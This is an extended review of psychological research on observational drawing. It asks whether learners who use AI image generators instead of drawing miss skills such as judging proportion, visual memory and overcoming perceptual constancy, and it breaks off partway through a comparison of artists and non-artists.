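# Do learners who use image generators instead of drawing from observation miss out on skills?

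## What drawing practice trains and what an image generator takes over

Observational drawing is drawing a thing while looking at it, to match how it appears from one viewpoint. In Renaissance Italy, people regarded drawing as the foundation of representational art. It lost ground in the twentieth century as artists turned to more conceptual work, but interest in it has begun to return, according to the psychologist Chamberlain in *The Development of Expertise in the Visual Arts*. Chamberlain also notes that drawing ability no longer counts as either necessary or sufficient for creative work. Observational drawing is therefore a much narrower skill than "being good at art", and it is easier to measure because anyone can compare a drawing with the object.

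*Artists' Drawing Strategies Serve to Overcome Visual Processing Limitations* points out that most people draw casually as children, but accurate drawing from observation usually takes extensive practice. An image generator is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description, a sketch or another picture. Someone who has never practised drawing can use one to make a finished portrait in seconds, and a learner can spend an evening typing descriptions of chairs instead of drawing one.

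Whether that learner misses out depends on what the evening of drawing would have taught them and whether they would have drawn at all. Many people who use image generators would never have drawn, so the worry about lost practice applies only to those who would have.

### One cycle of a drawing

Someone drawing a mug looks at it and picks out one feature, such as the angle at which the handle leaves the side or how the height compares with the width. They hold that in memory while they look at the paper and draw a line. Then they look back, compare the line with the mug, and find that the handle is too fat. They correct it and move on to the next feature.

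Drawing from observation involves looking back at the subject many times. Tchalenko and Miall (2009), in *Eye–hand strategies in copying complex lines*, tracked the eyes of ten first-term drawing students in London as they copied caricature heads in profile. With the original and the copy side by side, the students looked back at the original about 56 times a minute on average. The rate can be lower when drawing from life. Tchalenko and Miall cite an earlier measurement of the portrait painter Humphrey Ocean, who looked at the sitter about 12 times a minute during a five-hour pencil portrait. At that rate, one portrait involves about 3,600 rounds of looking and drawing.

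Researchers disagree about the memory step. The usual account is that the person memorizes a detail, turns to the paper and draws it until the mental image fades. Tchalenko and Miall propose that the hand can also pick up the shape while the person is still looking at the original, without relying on a mental image. Their students looked at the original for 46% of the time on average, and mostly kept drawing while they did. When the students could not see the paper, they still got the shape of a forehead or a chin about right, but they got the proportions between the parts wrong. People therefore seem to look at the paper mainly to put the line in the right place. In *The gaze-shift strategy in drawing*, Tchalenko, Nam and colleagues likewise describe switching the gaze back and forth as the most common strategy, with some "blind" drawing mixed in.

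Tchalenko and Miall say that either account may prevail, depending on the artist and the stage of the drawing. Their students had drawn since childhood or secondary school and were copying flat lines, so a beginner drawing a real mug may work differently. The difference between the accounts matters here because it affects what repeated drawing would train. On the usual account it would be a memory for shapes, while on the other it would be a link between seeing and moving, which a person could hardly get without moving.

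The cycle might exercise at least five skills:

- judging proportion and angle
- selecting what matters and leaving out the rest
- visual memory, over a second or two at a time
- control of the line
- noticing errors

Chamberlain divides the research on drawing skill in much the same way, into perception, attention, memory, decisions about what to depict, and motor processing. Drawing practice might train all five, but people can repeat a task for years without getting better at it, so only evidence about learners can show which of them improve with practice.

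### What remains when the tool draws

Suppose the same person instead types "a chipped blue mug on a wooden table, morning light" and the generator returns four pictures. The person has selected some details in words, by mentioning the chip and the light but not the pattern on the table. But the description doesn't specify any of the angles or proportions that the drawer had to settle. The person doesn't have to look at a mug, hold a slope in memory for a second or steer a line.

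Comparing survives, in a changed form. The person compares four finished pictures with one another and with what they had in mind, then picks one or rewrites the prompt. That takes judgement, and someone who does it hundreds of times may well get better at it. What has gone is the outside standard. A real mug shows the drawer that the handle is too fat, whether or not the drawer had any idea of how fat it should be. An intention is much vaguer than a mug, and it tends to shift towards whichever of the four pictures looks best. (A person could of course put a mug on the desk and prompt until the picture matched it. Then the outside standard is back, and so is some judging of proportion, though the hand still does nothing except type.)

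When a learner gives the generator a sketch, how much they practised depends on where the sketch came from. If they drew it from the mug, they went through the whole cycle while sketching, and the generator only replaced the finishing. But a generator that follows the sketch loosely will turn a handle drawn too fat into a normal one, and the learner may never notice the mistake. If they drew the sketch from imagination, they practised line control and some selecting, but had nothing to look at and measure. If they supplied a photograph instead, they practised about as much drawing as someone who typed a prompt.

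So learners who use image generators can differ in how much they practise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and skill in technical training, argues that a learner working on code or proofs can delegate the task to the tool or keep practising alongside it, and that the output does not show which they did. Similarly, a teacher who receives a good picture of a mug cannot tell from it how many times the student looked at a real one.

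### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Deskilling is the loss of skill, in a person or a trade, when a tool takes over the work that exercised it. The word is older than computers. O'Toole (2017), in *Upskill Your Career*, a post to a mailing list on American English, traced the verb to a 1938 speech by the head of Britain's air staff, who thought it possible to "de-skill" jobs in building aircraft but not the inspection of them. (Choosing among four pictures is inspection too.)

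The idea of *de-skilling* owes most to Harry Braverman, who argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers had taken the planning of work away from the people who did it and left them with simple tasks that needed little training. According to a sociology dictionary, national workforce statistics tend not to support his conclusion that work was becoming less skilled, because some skilled occupations disappeared while others became more skilled and new ones grew. Image generators also fit his argument awkwardly, since the person typing a prompt still plans the picture and gives up the manual work, the reverse of what he described. His remark about newcomers from farms describes the learner's position well. He wrote that they entered jobs that were already degraded and took the organisation of work as given, because they had never known the craft. These workers had not lost a skill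 themselves, although the trade had.

Those newcomers are an example of failure to acquire, in which a learner never gains a skill because a tool did the practice. In skill decay, a trained person gets worse at something for lack of practice, like an illustrator who drew every day for ten years, used a generator for the next three, and now finds that her portraits come out lopsided. Writers do not always distinguish the two. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (Shukla, Bui and colleagues, 2025) uses "deskilling" both for losing skills and for being kept from developing them. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for the loss of skills already acquired, with "skill decay" as a synonym, and calls the other problem "upskilling inhibition".

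Some medical writers call the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, *New England Journal of Medicine*, August 2025) defines it as "failure to develop essential competencies". Abdulnour and colleagues cite an earlier work at that point, so they may not have coined the word. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing never-skilling, deskilling and "mis-skilling" (picking up the AI's mistakes) as a set. But Berzin and Topol's article came out in *The Lancet* in October 2025, after Abdulnour and colleagues had used all three words in one sentence.

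Failure to acquire a skill (never-skilling) is harder to detect than loss of one, because the learner has no earlier level to fall from. If the illustrator were tested before and after her three years with the generator, her score would drop. A fifteen-year-old who has used a generator from the start would score low both times, though the second score may be slightly higher. The gap shows only when the learner is compared with similar people who spent the same time drawing. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) make this argument about medical trainees in *AI as Teammate*, but they call it a conjecture and say that direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees is still absent.

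Effort can make the problem even harder to notice. *Neverskilling*, by the physician who blogs as samirgrovermd, describes a hypothetical trainee who does nearly all their early colonoscopies with software that draws a box around anything suspicious. The trainee is busy and attentive but gets very little practice at searching the screen without help. Similarly, a student who spends four hours refining prompts is working hard but isn't practicing drawing from observation.

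### Testing the learner without the tool

An unaided test, taken without the image generator, shows what the student can do. The student could have half an hour to draw a mug with pencil and paper, after which an assessor measures how closely the drawing matches the mug.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experimental study of what people learn from predictive AI in cancer diagnosis, separates performance with AI from performance without it after a period of access. Only performance without the AI shows whether the person has learned anything, because good results with it depend on both the person and the tool, and the results don't show how much each contributed. The gap between assisted and unassisted performance is likely to be widest for novices, whose assisted work can improve the most while their own ability stays the same. Shukla and colleagues, drawing on older research on automation,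 similarly note that an efficient system can hide its operator's poor performance. Testing people without the tool does not presuppose that the tool does harm. A student who has studied several hundred generated portraits may have learned something about where shadows fall, and if so, a pencil test should detect it.

A single score on an unaided test still does not show what caused it. Art students draw better than physics students, but many already drew well at twelve, which is partly why they applied to art school. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that existed before the training and helped decide who took it. Chamberlain found almost no studies that could separate practice from talent in visual art. Selection will also affect any comparison of people who chose image generators with people who chose pencils, because those who found drawing hard had more reason to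 choose the generator.

Random assignment, which places people in groups by chance, allows later differences to be attributed to the treatment. A researcher could toss a coin for each of sixty beginners, so that about half draw still lifes for ten weeks and the rest make them with an image generator. The naturally gifted would then be split roughly equally between the two groups.

How much a learner misses by skipping drawing practice depends partly on transfer, which is improvement on a task that was not itself practised. For example, ten weeks of drawing mugs might also make someone better at drawing hands. Without transfer, a learner who skipped that practice would miss little beyond skill at drawing mugs.

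### Which evidence bears most directly on the question

From the most direct to the least, the kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows.

1. **A long trial with an unaided drawing test.** Learners would draw or use an image generator for weeks, by random assignment, and then all of them would draw without help. Nobody seems to have published such a trial.
2. **Shorter trials with image generators.** These involve the right tool. But an hour or two is too little time to gain much skill or to miss much, and scores for pictures made with the tool do not measure drawing.
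3. **Studies that follow a drawing course over time.** They can show whether practice builds the skills in the first place. If it does, a learner who skips the practice probably goes without, unless working with a generator happens to build the same skills.
4. **Experiments on AI and learning in other skills.** Some have random assignment and an unaided test, which makes them better designed than most research on drawing. The leap is from those skills to this one. A reader who thinks that learning works much the same way everywhere could fairly put them above the drawing courses.
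5. **Comparisons of people who draw with people who do not.** They concern the right skills, but selection effects run all through them.
6. **The records of calculators and handwriting.** They cover decades, which research on image generators cannot yet do, but both the tools and the skills are different.
7. **Reports from workplaces.** People in studios and clinics can notice a colleague getting worse. They are badly placed to notice a skill that a newcomer never had.

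Theories of how drawing skill develops are not included in the ranking. They cannot show that learners have missed out on any skills, but they suggest which skills to test.

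## How drawing is thought to build a visual vocabulary

Most adults can see a mug clearly and control a pencil well enough to write, yet they draw mugs inaccurately. In *The genesis of errors in drawing*, Chamberlain and Wagemans find this puzzling because healthy adults seem to differ little in how a scene looks to them or in how finely they can move their hands. Theories of drawing skill try to explain what most people lack. If only drawing can supply it, learners who use image generators instead will not acquire it.

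### What Cohen and Bennett blamed

The psychologists Dale Cohen and Susan Bennett published the best-known experiments on this puzzle in 1997, in *Why Can't Most People Draw What They See?* They thought a drawing could go wrong in four ways:

- the person misperceives the object
- they choose badly which parts of it to draw, or how to show them
- their hand fails to make the mark they intended
- they misperceive their own drawing, and so leave its mistakes alone

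Marien (2013) reports in *The Adult Drawing Process* that college students made the drawings and other students judged them. Cohen and Bennett had students trace as well as draw in order to separate the causes. Ostrofsky (2020) explains in *Observational Drawing Research Methods* that someone who traces a photograph doesn't need to judge proportions or angles, because the lines are already there. They still have to decide which lines to trace and how thick to make them. If they trace another person's tracing, that person has already made most of those decisions, so they have little left to do but guide the pencil.

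| Task | Judging proportions and angles | Choosing lines | Controlling the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a photograph | yes | yes | yes |
| Drawing a tracing | yes | hardly | yes |
| Tracing a photograph | no | yes | yes |
| Tracing a tracing | no | hardly | yes |

The students made their largest errors when they drew freehand, and they could trace a tracing with very little error. Cohen and Bennett concluded that hand control hardly mattered and that the choice of lines was a minor source of error. They also found no correlation between how much students overrated their own drawings and how well they drew. They therefore attributed most of the error to the remaining explanation, that students misperceived the object. Cohen and Jones, in *How Shape Constancy Relates to Drawing Accuracy*, describe this reasoning as a process of elimination.

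This argument by elimination did not consider memory. Someone who draws a photograph freehand has to remember each shape long enough to put it on paper, but someone who traces it does not. Chamberlain and Wagemans point out that differences in visual memory could therefore account for the gap between drawing and tracing. The students may have seen the handle correctly but misremembered it as they drew.

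*Artists' Drawing Strategies Serve to Overcome Visual Processing Limitations* explains drawing skill as a way of working around the limits of vision and memory. People see fine detail only in the central one to five degrees of the visual field, so they never take in a whole picture at once. Their memory of what they see is also quickly distorted. Experiments on spatial memory have found distortions within 50 milliseconds of a shape's disappearance, with the remembered shape drifting towards a typical member of its category. On this explanation, skilled drawers see much as everyone else does but have learned when and where to look and how much to hold in memory at a time.

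Researchers have also questioned other parts of Cohen and Bennett's 1997 conclusions. A student who traces a photograph can draw as many lines as they like, which may hide poor choices about which lines to include. When researchers limited the number of lines, they found that these choices mattered more than Cohen and Bennett had thought. Later work also suggests that people who notice changes in their own drawing draw better.

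The finding about hand control has held up best, although tracing tests only whether a hand can follow an existing line. Drawing a curve on blank paper may be harder. Chamberlain and Wagemans accept that fine motor skill alone is unlikely to explain who draws well, but they think hand-eye coordination is critical. If they are right, a learner who types prompts misses out on little dexterity but does miss practice at looking at things in order to draw them.

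### Learning to see the flat shape

Perceptual constancy is the tendency to see an object's real size, shape or colour rather than the one it projects to the eye. A dinner plate at the far end of a table projects a thin ellipse but looks round. This helps people pick up the plate but makes it harder to draw, because the drawing has to show the ellipse.

One account of drawing skill is that people who draw learn to overcome constancy. In *Expertise in Drawing*, Kozbelt and Ostrofsky trace this idea to the Victorian critic John Ruskin, who thought painters had to recover an "innocent eye". In 1856, Ruskin described this as "a sort of childish perception of these flat stains of colour", seen with no thought of what they stood for. Claude Monet gave painters similar advice, telling them to forget the tree or house in front of them and paint a little square of blue here and a streak of yellow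 there.

Constancy is easy to demonstrate in people with no special interest in art. Cohen and Jones stopped 48 students on a university campus and showed each of them four photographs of the same window, taken from increasingly oblique angles. After 15 seconds the experimenter took the photograph away and handed over a sheet of 21 outlines, running from a rectangle to a sharply tapering shape. The students had to pick the outline that matched the photograph. They had instructions to ignore the fact that windows are rectangular, and an explanation of why this mattered. On average they still picked an outline about three steps too close to a rectangle. The error was nearly five steps for the window seen from 65 degrees to the side, and under two for the most and least oblique views. (The photograph had gone by the time they chose, so memory could have contributed here too.)

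*How perception impacts on drawings* (Mitchell, Ropar and colleagues, 2005) links errors in drawing to errors in seeing. The study used an illusion in which two identical parallelograms look quite different in shape when one is turned and both have table legs. People made severe errors when they tried to adjust one table top to match the other, though the illusion was weaker without the legs. People also copied the tables by hand less accurately than the bare parallelograms, although the shapes to be copied were the same. Those who misjudged the tables more also tended to draw them less accurately.

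This is good evidence that constancy can spoil a drawing, since the figures differed only in their legs. But a finished copy, legs included, is also a picture of a table, so the illusion should distort it as much as the original, and the two distortions should cancel. If I see a 40-degree slope as 50 degrees in both the original and my copy, my drawing will be right. Misperceiving the object is therefore not enough to explain errors in drawing it. The distortion must also be weaker on the paper than in the object. That could well happen while the drawing is half finished and doesn't yet look like a table, or when the object is a solid thing in a room and the drawing is flat.

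### Measuring the error in a cup rim

In the early 1930s the psychologist Robert Thouless devised a way to measure how far constancy shifts the shape people see toward the object's real shape. For example, if someone looks down at the rim of a mug with their line of sight at 30 degrees to the plane of the rim, the rim projects an ellipse with a height-to-width ratio of 0.5, the sine of 30 degrees. The ratio would be 1 (a full circle) from directly overhead and 0 (a straight line) with the eye level with the rim.

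Suppose a novice draws the rim with a ratio of 0.65. (That number is invented for illustration.) Thouless compared three shapes: the real one, *R*, which is 1 for a circle; the projected one, *S*, here 0.5; and the one that the person reports or draws, *P*, here 0.65. His index of regression to the real shape is

(log *P* − log *S*) / (log *R* − log *S*)

which for the novice's mug gives

(log 0.65 − log 0.5) / (log 1 − log 0.5) = 0.114 / 0.301 ≈ 0.38

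An index of 0 would mean that the novice drew exactly the ellipse that reached the eye, and an index of 1 would mean a full circle, as though the mug were seen from overhead. The novice's index of 0.38 is a little over a third of the way from the projected shape to the real one on a logarithmic scale. Without logarithms, the index would be 0.30. Nelson (1953), in *The Perception of a Form in a Dark Field*, explains that Thouless preferred logarithms because the simpler formula gave odd results for brightness and size, though either formula works for shape.

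Real errors can be larger than the invented one. Nelson reprints some of Thouless's data for one person. When a circle projected a ratio of 0.56, this person drew it at 0.78 on average, an index of 0.57. When the circle was further away and projected a ratio of only 0.255, they drew it at 0.47, an index of about 0.44. The drawings were off by about 0.22 both times, but the index was lower the second time because the projected ratio was much further from a full circle's ratio of 1.

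The index can also drop below 0. In *A Study of the Effect of Optical Magnification*, Miller (1950) had four psychology graduate students draw circles and ellipses at various tilts, hundreds of times each. They drew a circle tilted to project a ratio of 0.71 at 0.85 on average, an index of about 0.54. When they looked through field glasses with 2× magnification, they drew the same circle at 0.69, slightly flatter than the projection. Miller attributed the flattening to the optics of magnification, and the students had not been taught to see innocently between the two conditions.

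According to Nelson, Thouless also found that the pull towards the real shape weakened when he removed depth cues and did not seem to grow when people knew what the objects were. This fits the idea that constancy is part of seeing and has little to do with knowledge. Later psychologists were less sure, and Kozbelt and Ostrofsky cite several experiments in which people's ellipses came out too round, as if knowing the true shape had influenced their answers.

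The index measures the size of an error, not its cause. Our novice may have drawn 0.65 because the rim looked like 0.65. They may equally have seen 0.5 but remembered something rounder, or paid little attention to the rim and drawn the oval they always put on top of a cup. A teacher could narrow down the cause by asking the novice to pick the matching ellipse from a row of them. If the novice points to 0.5 and then draws 0.65, their eyesight did not cause the error.

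Practice may not work by removing constancy. Kozbelt and Ostrofsky find no strong evidence that anyone can suppress it completely, and comparisons of artists with other people have had mixed results. Chamberlain and Wagemans suggest a milder version of the innocent eye, in which practised drawers see the same round-looking rim as everyone else but have learned to attend to its height and width instead of to the fact that it is a rim.

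### Learning what to look for

The art historian Ernst Gombrich rejected the idea of an innocent eye. In *Art and Illusion* (1960), he argued that nobody copies appearances directly, because a flat picture loses information and the artist has to decide what to keep. A painting can be convincing even though none of its shades match those in the scene. He thought painters manage this because they know how to depict things.

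That knowledge takes the form of schemas, which are remembered patterns for depicting kinds of things, such as a stock way to draw a hand. Gombrich called the process of drawing from a schema and adjusting it "schema and correction". Someone drawing a mug starts from a stock mug made of two upright lines, an oval on top, a curve at the bottom and a C for the handle. They draw some of it, compare it with the mug on the table, see that this handle is squarer than a C, and change it. So the knowledge comes before looking and guides where the person looks. Someone with no stock mug would have to discover that the curve at the bottom matters.

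On the constancy account, knowledge of mugs is an obstacle to drawing them, but for Gombrich it is the starting point. Kozbelt and Ostrofsky ease the conflict by pointing out that the two sides mean different kinds of knowledge. Knowing that mugs are round helps people drink from them, while knowing that the bottom of a mug curves more than the rim when seen from above is specialised, a bit artificial, and useful only for drawing.

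There is evidence that people rely on stock patterns even with the object in front of them. In an experiment that Chamberlain and Wagemans describe, Matthews and Adams asked people to draw a cylinder from imagination and then a real one. The proportions of the first drawing partly predicted those of the second. Other researchers have found the same with faces. This is only a correlation, and a person who draws all ovals too fat would produce it even without a stored pattern for cylinders.

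A stronger test used the position of the eyes, which sit about halfway down the head. Most beginners draw them too high. Ostrofsky, Kozbelt and two colleagues studied people with no drawing experience and told a random subset where the eyes belong. Kozbelt and Ostrofsky report that this group then placed the eyes more accurately when drawing a face from observation, without any practice. A learner who has never drawn could learn this piece of the vocabulary from a sentence in a book and use it to notice that a generated face has its eyes in the wrong place.

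Much of the vocabulary is harder to put into words. Kozbelt and Ostrofsky mention the coordination of seeing and moving in particular. They quote Gombrich, who was citing the Roman teacher Quintilian, on the limits of instruction: "Not everything that art can achieve can be passed on." For example, a learner who knows that eyes go halfway down the head may still struggle to find halfway on a head that is tilted, foreshortened and covered in hair.

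Schemas can also make drawings less accurate. In a 1932 experiment, people saw ambiguous line drawings with labels and later drew them from memory. Their drawings looked more like typical examples of the labelled objects than the originals had. This is why drawing teachers often advise students to "draw what you see, not what you know". A popular exercise is to copy a picture upside down, which makes a face harder to recognise, so the student attends to its lines. If familiar schemas were the main problem, this exercise should help a great deal. Chamberlain and Wagemans found one experiment in which it made no difference and another in which it gave a small benefit, but only when people with artistic expertise judged the drawings. In the experiments on faces that Ostrofsky reviews, turning the model upside down either made no difference or made the drawings worse. The results may differ for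 objects such as chairs or mugs, which few people have tested.

*Artists' Drawing Strategies Serve to Overcome Visual Processing Limitations* describes using schemas as a trade-off. A person who recognises a shape as a circle can remember "circle" and draw it. This saves time because they look back at the object less often, but they may miss that the shape isn't quite a circle. On this view, a schema helps a person cope with poor memory and makes the drawing less accurate only when they stop checking. The paper adds that researchers know relatively little about which experiences give artists their schemas. These schemas may come from drawing, looking at other drawings, textbooks, or all of these.

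### A vocabulary learned from other people's pictures

The linguist Neil Cohn (2012) argues in *Explaining 'I Can't Draw'* that drawing is structured like a language. In his account, people who draw have a visual vocabulary, a remembered stock of forms and ways to draw them, which they combine by rules to make new pictures, much as speakers combine words. Children learn these schemas from the drawings around them, just as they learn words from the people around them.

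Cohn thinks that adults who "can't draw" lack enough practice and exposure to other people's drawings, rather than talent. They are left with a basic system, which he compares to the simple sign systems that children develop when they grow up without a language. Stick figures would be an example. In a later paper, *Framing "I can't draw"*, he says that most people in the United States and Europe can't draw, while Japanese children are far more proficient. He attributes the difference partly to culture. Western teachers have often discouraged children from imitating pictures, and he thinks children learn a visual vocabulary by imitating.

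The Japanese comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence on its own. Children in the two places differ in schooling, how much they write by hand and how many comics they read, and any of these might matter.

Cohn's claim about sources has some older support. In the 1970s, the American art educators Brent and Marjorie Wilson interviewed young people about where the images in their drawings came from. The Wilsons could trace nearly all of the images to existing pictures, including comics, television and other people's drawings. This contradicted a common belief in art education that children draw from their own inner vision unless adults interfere. It is weaker evidence on whether pictures are the best teachers, because a teenager who wants to draw a superhero has no live model and has to use a picture.

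"Schema" has a looser meaning than Cohn's comparison with vocabulary may suggest. The NSCAD Drawing Lab, at an art college in Canada, uses it for whatever a person brings to each glance at the subject, including a general idea of the finished drawing or a set of learned strategies. A strategy such as "get the big shapes down first" works for any subject, so it transfers more widely than a stock pattern for drawing one thing. A person who has learned to compare heights with widths can make some attempt at subjects for which they have no stock pattern.

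Kozbelt and Ostrofsky use a comparison with chess to argue that drawing skill is more than a stock of pictures. Grandmasters can look at a board from a real game for a few seconds and then rebuild the positions of about two dozen pieces. When the pieces are arranged meaninglessly, their advantage over weaker players largely disappears, because it depends on familiar patterns. Artists also accumulate patterns, but they can draw objects they have never seen before, such as an unfamiliar piece of machinery.

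Cohn could reply that speakers also produce sentences they have never heard, and that a person who has patterns for cylinders, joints and shadows can combine them to draw a machine. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the patterns can be as small as a curve or a junction between two lines, almost any drawing will count as a combination of patterns, and the theory will rule out little.

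### Learners who copy but never draw from life

Cohn's and Gombrich's accounts differ on a teenager who has copied comics every day for six years but has never drawn a real object from observation. For Cohn, copying is an ordinary way to learn to draw, perhaps the main one, and the teenager should be fluent because they have had both exposure and practice. For Gombrich, their training is incomplete, because they have plenty of schemas but little experience of correcting them against real things. If they draw a mug on a table, they are likely to draw it the way their favourite comic does, whatever the real mug looks like.

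According to the constancy account, the teenager has missed the essential exercise, because the comic artist had already turned the round rim into a flat ellipse and the teenager only had to copy it. The teenager would therefore draw the rim of a real mug too round, like any beginner. But the evidence for the account weakens this prediction. The tables that fooled people were line drawings and the windows were photographs, so pictures trigger constancy too, and someone who copies thousands of them accurately has presumably had to deal with it.

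The disagreement is hard to settle because nearly all the research concerns copying. *Artists' Drawing Strategies Serve to Overcome Visual Processing Limitations* calls precise copying an artificial task, since anyone who needed an exact copy could trace it or take a photograph. Drawing from life also requires the person to choose a viewpoint, compose the picture on the page, find lines in a scene that has none, and reconcile the slightly different views from two eyes and a moving head. The teenager has practised none of that, but they have practised looking back and forth, judging proportions against a standard and correcting lines, so they are much better placed than someone who has only looked at comics.

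Brain injuries hint that the ability to draw from life can be impaired separately from the ability to draw from memory. *Drawing as a versatile cognitive tool* (Fan, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of patients who ignored the left side of things after brain damage. Some left out the left side when they drew from life but included it when they drew from memory. Their stock of forms and their hand control were evidently intact, but they could not take in everything in front of them. A healthy learner might have the same imbalance after building up a stock of forms without ever practising on real objects.

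### Drawing things and recognising them

If drawing builds knowledge of what things look like, it might also help people recognise them. Fan, Yamins and Turk-Browne reported in 2018 that people who learned to draw particular objects more recognisably also became better at recognising those objects. This suggests that practice can change how people see the objects they draw, and makes it less likely that drawing is only a skill of making marks on paper.

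This finding has limited relevance to the question of image generators, because people improved at recognising the objects they had drawn, which is much narrower than a general gain in observation. A drawing can also be recognisable without being accurate. For example, a circle with two dots and a curved line is immediately recognisable as a face, although it doesn't match any real person's face.

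Fan and colleagues conclude from their review that drawing combines perception, memory and a sense of what other people will understand, and that the mix depends on the drawing's purpose. A portrait relies more on perception, while a diagram relies more on knowledge. The old theory that pictures work by resemblance is right about some drawings, and the old theory that they work by convention is right about others. This suggests that the constancy account and the schema account may explain different kinds of drawing. A student drawing a mug for an observation exercise needs to see how tall the ellipse of the rim looks, but one sketching a mug on a whiteboard to explain a recipe needs only a generic mug they already know how to draw.

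The review also shows how much people can recognise in pictures without practice. Five-month-old infants are sensitive to the match between a line drawing and a real object. Adults in communities with no tradition of pictures and little contact with Western media can recognise line drawings of familiar things. Experience still helps, since children get much better between the ages of two and ten at telling what a drawing depicts. But people learn to recognise pictures early and with fairly little practice, while drawing is harder to learn. Almost every adult who draws badly has been looking at well-made pictures for decades, so ordinary looking has not been enough to teach them to draw well.

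### What seeing generated pictures might teach

If drawing skill consists in overcoming constancy, a learner who sees hundreds of generated pictures a week but never draws should gain almost none of it. They see a generated mug as having a round rim, and nothing makes them notice that the ellipse in the picture is half as high as it is wide. On an unaided test, they should draw the rim as fat as any beginner would.

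The memory explanation leads to a similar result. The learner has never had to keep a shape in mind between looking at an object and drawing it, so they have had no reason to develop ways of doing so. They might still gain some perceptual skill. *Artists' Drawing Strategies Serve to Overcome Visual Processing Limitations* notes that experts in medical imaging also outperform novices on perceptual tasks, partly because they choose better places to look, and suggests that other visually demanding work might have the same effect. Someone who spends hours checking generated hands for extra fingers could become good at spotting errors in hands, but would not necessarily be able to draw one.

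Gombrich's theory allows for more benefit from image generators. A person who studies how light falls across generated faces may learn what to look for, and the eye-placement experiment shows that an idea alone can improve a drawing. But they get no correction, because they never draw a line that could turn out wrong.

In Cohn's theory, people learn to draw from the pictures they see, so having more pictures should help, provided learners also practice drawing. Someone who listens to a language for years without speaking it will understand far more than they can say, and the same could happen to someone who looks at pictures without drawing. The kind of picture also matters. A child can imitate the visible lines of a comic one by one, while a glossy generated image shows no strokes and gives no clue about what to draw first. A learner who asked an image generator for simple line drawings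 and copied them with a pencil would be doing what Cohn recommends, and under his theory it would hardly matter that a machine had made them.

Age might matter too. In the summary of a talk at the École normale supérieure in Paris, Cohn says that people build their visual vocabulary during a sensitive period similar to the one for language. If so, a child who uses a generator instead of drawing between the ages of five and fifteen could lose something that is hard to make up later, while an adult beginner would mostly lose time. But the idea relies heavily on the comparison with language, and plenty of adults do learn to draw.

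Existing research on artists can't show which of these predictions is right. Kozbelt and Ostrofsky observe that psychologists have mostly studied people who make art, and rarely critics or art historians, who spend their working lives looking closely at pictures and may never draw. Critics and art historians most resemble devoted users of image generators. If art historians judged angles and proportions as well as painters do, the case for drawing would be much weaker.

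## People who draw compared with people who do not

Adults who have drawn very little since childhood are the closest existing comparison for learners who use image generators and never draw from observation. If drawing improves visual perception, people who draw should score higher than these adults on tests of it. Psychologists have often checked this by giving the same tests to art students and students of other subjects.

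### Kozbelt's comparison of drawing and seeing

In 2001 the psychologist Aaron Kozbelt gave artists and non-artists twelve drawing tasks and four perception tasks that involved no drawing. According to *Artists as Experts in Visual Cognition* (Chamberlain, Drake and colleagues, 2017), the drawing tasks mostly involved copying line drawings, and judges rated the copies for accuracy. In the perception tasks, people rotated shapes in their heads, looked for a simple shape inside a complicated pattern, and named the subjects of blurred or fragmented pictures. The artists did better on both kinds of task, and people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the other.

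Kozbelt then used regression to test how much of the artists' advantage on each kind of task remained after allowing for scores on the other. They still had a clear advantage in drawing after he allowed for perception, but little of their advantage in perception remained after he allowed for drawing. He concluded that the perceptual advantage was a subset of drawing skill, which would mean that artists see better only in the ways that help them draw.

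Chamberlain and colleagues repeated the calculation with 71 students. When the researchers adjusted for perception, the art students were still 1.14 standard deviations ahead in drawing. A lead of one standard deviation means that the average member of one group beats about 84% of the other. When they adjusted for drawing, the art students were still 0.55 standard deviations ahead in perception. The pattern resembles Kozbelt's, but "subset" is too strong a word because drawing scores left a fair-sized part of the perceptual advantage unexplained.

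The unequal differences that remained between the groups could also appear if drawing had never improved anyone's perception. Art students get into art school partly by drawing well, so a drawing test measures the skill that separates the two groups. The perception tests measure abilities only loosely related to that skill. In the repeat study, drawing and perception scores shared only about 6% of their variation.

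### How large the gaps are

Chamberlain and colleagues tested 42 first-year students at the Pratt Institute, an art and design college in Brooklyn, and 37 psychology students at Brooklyn College who had hardly ever drawn. In *Artists Have Superior Local and Global Processing Abilities but Show a Preference* (2024), Drake, Riccio and colleagues gave many of the same tests to 40 first-year Pratt students and 41 students of other subjects.

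Both teams gave people ten minutes to draw a still life that included a cup, a bowl and a fork, and had judges sort the drawings into seven piles from worst to best. In the earlier study, the art students averaged 3.5 out of 7 and the psychology students 2.0. The art students drew much better than the psychology students but not especially well, and some of Pratt's drawing teachers told the researchers that many first-years had not yet learned to draw very well.

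The table shows the percentage of the variation in each test's scores that is associated with being an art student. At 0%, the two groups would have the same average score.

| Test | Chamberlain and colleagues | Drake and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a still life | 38% | 41% |
| Finding hidden figures | 8% | 7% |
| Mental rotation | 3% (could be chance) | 8% |
| Naming blurred pictures | 0.2% (could be chance) | 13.5% |
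| Resisting visual illusions | 2% or less (could be chance) | not tested |

All of these figures except the 38% are adjusted for the art students' higher scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning. In both studies, the gap in drawing is more than twice as large as the gap on any test of seeing. Adults who don't draw are much worse at drawing than those who do, but they are only a little worse on some tests of seeing and no worse on others.

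### Constancy and illusions

Size constancy makes a distant object look larger than the image it projects to the eye. Ostrofsky, Kozbelt and Seidel, in *Perceptual Constancies and Visual Selection as Predictors of Realistic Drawing Skill* (2012), tested whether this affects artists less. They showed 15 artists and 33 non-artists two spheres on a screen, against a background in perspective that made the upper sphere look further away. Participants tried to match the lower sphere to the upper one's actual size on the screen. The non-artists made it about 20% too large and the artists about 15%. The artists were more accurate with the three smaller sizes of sphere but not with the two larger ones, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the depth cues.

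*Is artists' perception more veridical?* (Perdreau and Cavanagh, 2013) reports a similar experiment that found no advantage for artists. It compared 14 non-artists, nine students from the École des Beaux-Arts in Paris and 14 professional artists. Everyone had to match the height of a cylinder that stood on a perspective grid, as if measuring it on the screen with their fingers. The grid misled all three groups about equally. Experience ranged from none to 41 years, and people with more of it did no better.

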